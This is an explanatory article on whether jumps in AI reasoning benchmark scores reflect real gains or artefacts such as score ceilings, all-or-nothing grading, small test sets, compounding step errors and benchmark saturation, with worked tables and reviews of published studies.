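# Telling real leaps in AI reasoning from jumps made by the test

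## What a jump in a reasoning score can and cannot show

Artificial intelligence researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and over time. Scores on benchmarks of reasoning, such as mathematics problems, logic puzzles and programming tasks, often climb gradually as developers train larger models on more data, but sometimes they jump. A jump can mean that models quickly became much better at reasoning. It can also come from the test, for instance from its scoring rule, the range of scores it can register, or a change in the conditions under which models took it. Researchers have argued about this since 2022. The debate became more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

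### Scores and abilities

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number is the metric. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, a model earns a point for each short answer that exactly matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes GSM8K's target as multi-step mathematical reasoning. That ability can't be observed directly, but the number of matching answers is evidence of it, much as an exam mark is evidence of what a student knows.

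The strength of the evidence depends partly on the items, which are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score would not predict how well a model does on similar problems with larger numbers. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

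A benchmark labelled "reasoning" also may not measure reasoning specifically. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed with each other about as closely as they did with rankings on benchmarks of other capabilities, such as knowledge. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had found something similar in 77 models, where a single weighted average of all the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation. So a jump on a reasoning benchmark may show only that a model got better in general. These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because both studies compared models of very different sizes. Larger models tend to score higher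 on every benchmark, which could hide a narrower difference.

### Floors and ceilings

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it can give whatever the model's ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, has a floor of 25%, since guessing at random among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Its ceiling is about 93%. The journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so even a perfect solver would lose those marks.

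An imaginary test with the same floor and ceiling shows how this affects a trend. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and the share of items a model can solve follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−ability)). The model earns credit on 93% of the items it can solve and on 25% of the rest by luck. Its expected score in percent is 25 + 68 × (share it can solve).

| Year | Ability | Share solved | Score | Gain over previous year |
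|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 28.2 | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 33.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 43.3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 59.0 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 74.7 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 84.9 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 89.8 | 4.9 |

Ability grows at a steady rate in this example, but the yearly gain in score triples between year 2 and year 4 and then falls. Someone who saw only the first four scores might well announce a breakthrough. The S-curve is an assumption, and a different curve would give different gains, but scores on any test with a floor and a ceiling must flatten at both ends.

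MMLU scores rose quickly until 2023 and only slightly afterward. According to Lee, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4o then scored 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Models kept improving on a different test. The evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer four minutes, and that o1, released in December 2024, could complete tasks that take 40 minutes. The small MMLU gains after 2023 therefore don't show that progress almost stopped. MMLU had reached saturation, which means that top models score near the ceiling and the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found saturation widespread across 60 text benchmarks.

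### Four things people call a jump

The simplest kind of jump is a sudden rise in one score, such as the 42-point gain on MMLU between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Steady progress through the middle of a test's range can produce such a rise, as the table shows.

A level shift is a one-off jump in a trend, after which growth may continue at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Suppose an index of ability has been rising by six points a year. A level shift of eight points puts models 14 points up after twelve months, and so does a slope change to 14 points a year. An observer can't tell from the latest score which one happened. Two years after that, models are 26 points above the start if it was a level shift and 42 if it was a slope change.

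The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, it puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for non-reasoning models. A one-off jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

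People also use "jump" to mean a new kind of ability that earlier models lacked. This is a much stronger claim, and a score is poor evidence for it. A model that goes from 0% to 60% on a planning test may have acquired a new way of working, or it may have become somewhat more reliable at steps it could already do one at a time.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper plotted scores against the computation used to train each model. On many tasks, scores stayed near random guessing until some threshold of scale, then rose well above chance. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), the GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training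 compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA family improved sharply only at 68 billion.

"Smaller" here refers to scale, and the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed near chance, while a version of Google's PaLM did better with fewer parameters and less training compute. They also acknowledged that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this point central to their argument that emergence is mostly a product of the metric.

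Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the definition of emergence combines sharpness, an almost instantaneous change from absent to present, with unpredictability about the scale at which the change occurs. Each claim needs its own evidence. Ruan and colleagues showed that several supposedly emergent tasks follow a smooth S-curve whose rise they could predict from small models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) worked with models that still scored at chance. They trained these models further on varying numbers of examples from the task, which made the rise appear in weaker models, and then extrapolated back to estimate when models without that extra training would rise above chance. In some cases their estimates were correct for models with up to four times the training compute. A sharp rise can therefore be predictable. Forecasts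 can also miss a gradual rise if they extend the old line and the trend bends gently upward.

A smooth curve found afterwards does not make the original rise predictable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a measure of gradual progress helps forecasters only if they can identify it beforehand. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on six tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer improved while accuracy was still flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

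Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense of the physicist Philip Anderson, who meant new properties that appear as systems grow more complex. To show emergence in that sense, they want evidence of a new mechanism inside the model. This seems right, and it means that test scores mostly can't establish a jump in the strongest sense of the word.

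### When a leap is real

Test scores can support the more modest claim that a leap is real under the working definition. A leap meets that definition if ability rose faster than the earlier trend predicts, and the rise persists with other reasonable metrics, new questions and fixed test conditions.

Because a leap is judged against a trend, a large gain does not count as one if models had been making equally large gains all along. Identifying a leap also requires enough earlier data to establish the trend. For the one measure that showed no acceleration, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break there. Checking other metrics guards against a rise that appears under only one scoring rule. Testing on fresh items guards against gains from a model having seen the questions in training, or from skill that is limited to the peculiarities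 of one question set, such as AIME's convenient numbers.

Fixed conditions matter because a better harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model during a test, can raise the score of an unchanged model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which pools about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, splits OpenAI's results on one set of hacking challenges into two series because OpenAI used one setup for models up to o3 and another from GPT-5 on.

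The definition covers both level shifts and slope changes. It doesn't restrict the cause, so a rise that came from a new training method counts if it passes the checks. People can still reasonably disagree about whether conditions stayed fixed, for example when a new model does better because it takes far longer on each item.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend on whether a jump in scores is real. In April 2026, Lee noted that if the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every six or seven months, models should manage month-long tasks, or 160 hours of human work, in 2028. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, which is just under four doublings short of 160. Models would get there in spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in spring 2027 if it took four. Lee thought nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration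 of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

Safety decisions also depend on how jumps in scores are interpreted. Under a voluntary policy, Anthropic judges whether each new model has crossed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model saturates many of its most objective tests. That left it with weaker methods, such as looking for acceleration in performance trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and collecting impressions from its own staff. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research, including AI research. The model's gains were above the previous trend, so Anthropic had to decide whether AI-driven research had caused them. It concluded that other factors had caused the gains and that its overall assessment of risk still held, though with less confidence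 than before. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a variant without the usual safeguards scored in the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation. It treated the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets.

A saturated test hides real leaps. This error draws less suspicion than the opposite one, in which a rise looks bigger than it is. In the imaginary test above, a model that gains one more unit of ability in year 8 scores 91.8%, while a model that gains two units, double the usual pace, scores 92.5%. The difference is about eight questions in a thousand, roughly as much as luck alone moves a score on a test of that length. *SimGuide* (2026) documents the same problem on a real benchmark, using five pairs of methods for giving an AI agent information about its user. The benchmark separated all five pairs when the agent ran on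 the relatively weak Llama 3.3 70B, three when it ran on GPT-4o and two when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This error affected public debate about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced a leap in hacking skill, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the confusion arose because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because scores on many of the benchmarks were near the maximum. The gap became visible once researchers released harder tests of the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's combined index put the final version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

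## All-or-nothing scoring and small test sets

Steady progress can look like a leap when the metric gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Under exact match, the usual metric of this kind, a model that gets three of a sum's four digits right scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. The effect is strongest for long answers, since one mistake anywhere makes the whole answer wrong. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden because they often miss the rare successes of weaker models.

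### From falling loss to a sudden rise

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. This loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that it follows a power law. For a model with N parameters:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

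Undoing the logarithm gives the probability p that the model gets one token right:

p = e^(−loss)

Suppose a task needs L correct tokens, and the model has the same chance p on each of them, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is then:

accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The expected number of wrong tokens is only L × (1 − p). The same arithmetic applies to steps of reasoning if one wrong step ruins the answer. The table below shows five imaginary models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

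| Model | Step accuracy | Expected wrong steps in 20 | 20-step tasks solved | 40-step tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 1% | 0.01% |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12% | 1.5% |
| C | 95% | 1 | 36% | 13% |
| D | 97.5% | 0.5 | 60% | 36% |
| E | 98.75% | 0.25 | 78% | 60% |

Each model makes half as many wrong steps as the one before, but the 20-step score starts near zero and then gains 24 points twice in a row. Meanwhile, the gains in step accuracy shrink from 10 points to about one. Progress across the same five models therefore seems to speed up on one metric and slow down on the other.

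The 40-step column is almost the 20-step column moved down by one row. In the formula above, a longer task has exactly the same curve on a logarithmic axis of model size, shifted toward larger models. The shift moves the flat beginning of the curve into the range of models that people test, so the rise seems sudden even though it is no steeper.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and use it as an approximation. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right, given that every earlier step was right, gives the exact success rate, whether or not errors are related. The formula goes wrong when it uses an average over easy and hard problems instead. Suppose a model never errs on half the problems and has 90% step accuracy on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, which predicts 36% success on 20-step problems. It actually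 solves 56%, which is all of the easy half and 12% of the hard half. Success can also fall below the prediction, for instance if errors become more likely late in a task.

### The step in multiple-choice grading

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. The usual metric gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise. If five successive models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 40%, 45%, 49%, 51% and 55%, their scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.

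The Brier score shows the gradual change. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. The five models score 0.36, 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20.

A whole benchmark jumps in this way only if models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size. If they cross it at a wide range of sizes, the average grade rises gradually, even though the grade on each question jumps from wrong to right.

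### Rescoring the claimed cases

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic results that were prominent in claims of emergence. They had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance rose sharply on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly instead.

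They also generated more test questions, and on the larger test even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the models' true accuracy was above zero even where the original test had scored them at zero. It is weaker evidence that accuracy didn't jump suddenly as models grew, because none of the four models they could use had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Results from four models could look smooth even if there was a jump somewhere in that range.

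"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looked for emergence in other model families using published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. It used an "emergence score", which divides the difference between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases in a hand-labelled list. This share is weaker evidence if the two metrics are used on most tasks, since they would then account for most of the claims anyway.

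Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs on BIG-Bench were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump in multiple-choice grade and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score.

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt transitions. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters, and a sharp rise appeared when the researchers gave credit only if every image in a short sequence was classified correctly.

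The image experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but they can't show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities. They also warn about chance findings. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, giving nearly 90,000 combinations in which someone could find a jump.

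### What a small test misses

A test with 100 items can't record a score between 0% and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this smallest step, one divided by the number of items, the test's resolution. Model A in the table solves 1.15% of 20-step tasks. The chance that it fails all 100 items is 0.9885^100, or about 31%, so in almost a third of such tests model A would appear unable to do the task at all. With 30 items the chance is 71%. A tester would need about 260 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

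A score of zero only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails all 100 items on a test, its true success rate could still be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the next model scores 12%, the success rate may have quadrupled or risen a thousandfold.

Luck also affects scores in the middle of the range. If two models each have a 50% chance of getting each item right, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about 18% of the time on a 100-item test, and about half the time on a 30-item test.

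Some current benchmarks combine strict scoring with very few items. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) has 30 items, each joining two to thirteen subproblems, and gives credit only for the right final answer. Swayne designed it this way to turn subproblems that models usually solve into items that they usually fail. If its errors were independent, a model that solves 90% of subproblems would solve about 25% of thirteen-part items. At 95% it would solve 51%, and at 97.5%, 72%. The benchmark is therefore likely to show a jump at some point even if progress is steady.

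OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of three models on Relay-Bench, with 13 items out of 30, or 43.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 61%. Only 50 of the three models' 90 responses contained a final answer the scoring script could read. Some models stopped early or reached a limit on tool use. A harness that made them finish could raise scores considerably without any change in the models.

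### Sampling until the model succeeds

Writing more items is one way to improve resolution. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead drew many more answers to the same items. Their method, PassUntil, goes through these steps for each item:

1. Sample an answer from the model and check it.
2. Keep sampling until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
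3. Count the total number of samples, K, and record r/K as the estimated success rate.
4. Stop if K reaches a cap, such as 100,000.

If the first correct answer comes on the 4,000th attempt and r is 1, the estimate is 0.025%. An ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded a zero.

Estimates with such a small r are rough, and they are too high on average because a lucky early success raises the estimate a lot. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven in 1,000 with r = 1 and about two in 1,000 with r = 2. The method is better at showing that a small model sometimes succeeds than at measuring how often.

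It also fails when guessing can succeed, as on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Hu and colleagues found a version of this problem in a task where models name a film from its plot in emojis. Some titles were common words that small models produced by accident, and large models did no better on them, so the researchers removed nine of the 50 items.

They then trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If accuracy equals e^(−L × loss) and loss follows a power law, then plotting log(−log(accuracy)) against the logarithm of model size gives a straight line. The results on programming problems, identifying films from emoji, and questions about dates all lay close to such a line. So the success rate was already rising steadily while it was still far too low for ordinary scoring to detect.

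The straight line also made forecasts possible. Using only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted that the largest model would solve 5.987% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It solved 5.990%, a relative difference of 0.05%. This was their most accurate forecast; the one for the emoji films was 19% too high. All the forecasts extrapolated only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters.

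Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an odd pattern from a few examples, such as writing dates with exclamation marks between the numbers. On five of them, success grew smoothly but faster than the standard law predicts. The other three lacked usable measurements for the smallest models. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

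All-or-nothing scoring of several steps doesn't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the standard law, the whole chain grows no faster than the law. Easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the steps that improve most slowly cause most of the failures. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that benefits more from scale takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fit better, but it had more adjustable numbers, and they call their validation superficial. Other researchers have reported transitions even under continuous metrics, so the metric can't account for every case.

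### How errors compound in long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the p^L formula for length to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. For step accuracy p and success rate s, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. These two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on 300-step tasks the first would score 5% and the second 74%.

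Sinha and colleagues measured length directly by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asking them to add up the numbers for a series of words. The models needed no outside knowledge and did not have to make a plan. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%. A fivefold difference in length can come from a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step.

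Step accuracy wasn't constant in practice. In a version with one word per turn and no written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then changed a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation history to wrong values. The model made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not.

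Under all-or-nothing scoring, this feedback can't lower the score, because the first error has already failed the run. The score falls faster than p^L only if errors become more likely even when every earlier step was correct. Sinha and colleagues also found this in smaller models as the conversation grew longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models such a decline as an error rate that rises linearly with depth. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, success on a 40-step task is 30%, compared with 67% if the rate stays at 1%.

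*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the simpler constant-rate formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where moving ten discs takes 1,023 steps. According to the paper, an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a 36% chance of success. It treats such figures as upper bounds, on the grounds that related errors can only make success less likely. This is wrong if the error rate is an average over all runs. For a given average, more runs finish without an error when the errors cluster in a few runs.

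*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. The models worked in simulated web services on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 subtasks. Their success rates on single subtasks predicted 41.4% success on the 20-subtask chains, but the observed rate was 74.4%, after the researchers excluded two groups containing many chains that no model could pass. For two-subtask chains, the predicted and observed rates agreed.

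Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so a 20-subtask chain has fewer than 20 chances to fail. Wan and colleagues think the rest comes from clustering, because a model that handles the early parts of a simulated service tends to handle the later parts too. The failures were concentrated. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent did all the required work correctly but returned a wrong or incomplete final answer, and nearly all of those runs came from two of the simulated services. The experiment didn't separate the effects of grading and clustering, so it is unclear how far the actual step errors are from being independent.

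In other results, accuracy drops more sharply than the formula predicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an algebra test in which GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. All seven models scored zero on problems with 11 or 12 steps. The paper attributes the failures to compounding errors and gives a rate of 5% per step as an illustration, but that rate would leave 54% success after 12 steps. Something else must have failed, such as the models' ability to keep track of long problems. Some of the reported scores were exactly 25% or 50%, which suggests that there were few questions at each length, so the drop may be less sharp than it looks.

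Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested the rule for two parts. They joined 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects and checked whether accuracy on a pair equals the product of the accuracies on its two questions, and whether the amount of reasoning equals the sum of the amounts for each question. Most of the reasoning models they tested did not follow this pattern.

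The number of steps to put into the formula is uncertain. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tokens are easy to predict from their surroundings and that only about 5–10% are decisive. This challenges the popular argument that language models must fail on long outputs because every token adds a chance of error. With a 1% error rate on each of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer would be 0.004%, but if only 90 of those tokens can go seriously wrong, it is 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this account from other people's findings and have not measured all its parts on one benchmark. Still, it helps explain why models write long coherent texts that the simple formula would rule out.

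In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-error idea to METR's software tasks, measuring length by the time a human needs. He suggested that an agent might have a fixed chance of failing per minute of human work, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. He offered this as a baseline for spotting deviations. In 2026 he and others fitted more flexible curves and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

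Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't support that conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same flattening, even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs are more informative. In 83% of METR's sets of runs, a model either passed the same task every time or failed it every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This means tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

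Using this agreement between runs, Zhao found no evidence that risk declines within a task. In METR's older data, the risk appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for tasks with measured human times. Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a task or that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest.

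### Checking and keeping correct steps

Compounding also depends on whether a system must start again after a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and required both answers to be right in the same attempt. The average success rate was 8.2% with one attempt and 33.3% when any one of up to 128 attempts could count. Many attempts may solve one of the two problems without any of them solving both.

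A harness can avoid this waste by checking each step and keeping the ones that pass. Liu and colleagues consider a hypothetical 100-step task in which the checker rejects half of all attempts and lets through a wrong step twice in 10,000. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system finishes correctly more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts in total on average. Without retries, the chance of passing 100 checks in a row would be less than 1 in 10^30.

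Voting can do the same job where no checker exists. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is right 90% of the time, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree. A lead of eight votes reduces the error rate to about two in 100 million per step, which gives a 98% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. Voting doesn't help on a question that the model consistently misunderstands, because those votes are not independent. But where these methods work, a benchmark score can rise from near zero to near 100% without any change to the underlying model.

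### Whether the jump in usefulness is real

The main objection to rescoring is that partly correct answers are often worthless. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, has argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a smooth curve under another metric doesn't explain why exact match rose when it did.

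Partial credit can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine gives the example of 100 + 278, where 376 is a much more accurate answer than −9.34. But a metric that counts wrong digits would give 978 the same credit as 376. A model can gain partial credit by learning that the answer should have three digits, without getting any better at addition.

The table of five models can be used to test the objection. Suppose a finished 20-step task is worth $100, a failed one is worth nothing, and each attempt costs $20 to run and check. On average, models A and B lose $19 and $8 per attempt, while C makes $16 and D makes $40. A company would have no reason to use B but a good reason to use C, so the change in usefulness is real. But it isn't evidence that ability began improving faster, because the error rate halved between B and C just as it had between A and B.

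The result changes if people can repair mistakes. Suppose a reviewer can find and fix each wrong step for $10, so that every task gets finished. The five models are then worth $60, $80, $90, $95 and $97.50 per task, before subtracting the $20 running cost. The largest gain is now between the first two models, and the jump disappears. All-or-nothing scores are a good guide to usefulness for work that nobody can easily check or correct, such as an agent's irreversible actions, but they understate the value of a weak model whose draft a person will edit.

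The timing of the jump also depends on how reliable the work must be. Someone who needs 95% success on 20-step tasks can't rely on model E, which succeeds on 78%, and would have to wait for the error rate to halve three more times. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. A constant error rate would make them only about three times shorter.

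## Saturated tests and the tests that replace them

Changing tests can also create an apparent jump. Once the best models score near a benchmark's ceiling, developers tend to stop reporting it and move to a harder one, where the same models score low. Progress then seems to slow at the end of the old test and speed up on the new one, even if ability grew steadily. Flawed questions make the scores harder to interpret, because they lower the real ceiling to an unknown score below 100%.

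### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* distinguishes saturation from stagnation. On a stagnated benchmark, the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically but still far from the ceiling. A better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

The researchers calculate an index of saturation from the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score. For a score s (written as a fraction) on n items, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). The researchers replace n with an effective test size, n^α, and set α to 0.5, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. They do this to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating the results.
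2. Combine the two errors into the standard error of the gap: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Convert the result into an index between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The effective test size is about 22, which gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. R is therefore 0.30 and the index, S, is 0.92, which is very high saturation.

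### What predicts saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with saturation higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones.

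The researchers suggest that developers keep optimising for the same fixed tests, although the data can't identify the cause. The older benchmarks were also written to challenge weaker models, so top scores on them would bunch together first even if no developer had tuned a model for them.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to support the claim in the paper's slides that private test sets have "no protective effect". If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%.

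The finding about test size partly comes from how the index is calculated. Suppose the first model on a leaderboard scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%. S is 0.89 if the test has 100 items, which counts as high saturation, but 0.32 if it has 10,000, which counts as moderate. Larger tests do separate models better, but a regression of S on test size will show a link whether or not size has any other effect on how scores develop.

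The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to a ceiling, although the definition requires it. The researchers use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling by assumption. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in their highest category of saturation. For a given gap, the index goes down as scores approach 100%, because the standard error shrinks.

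The choice of α greatly affects the index. The table shows the index recalculated with the full number of items (α = 1) for four benchmarks, including the programming test LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
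| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

When the index uses the full test size, MATH-500 no longer counts as highly saturated, even though its best score is over 99%, while LiveBench, at 79%, is on the borderline. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in their original category, out of five, and changing it to 0 left 23.3%. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth left 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. So the index is reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the settings.

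### A false stall and a false leap

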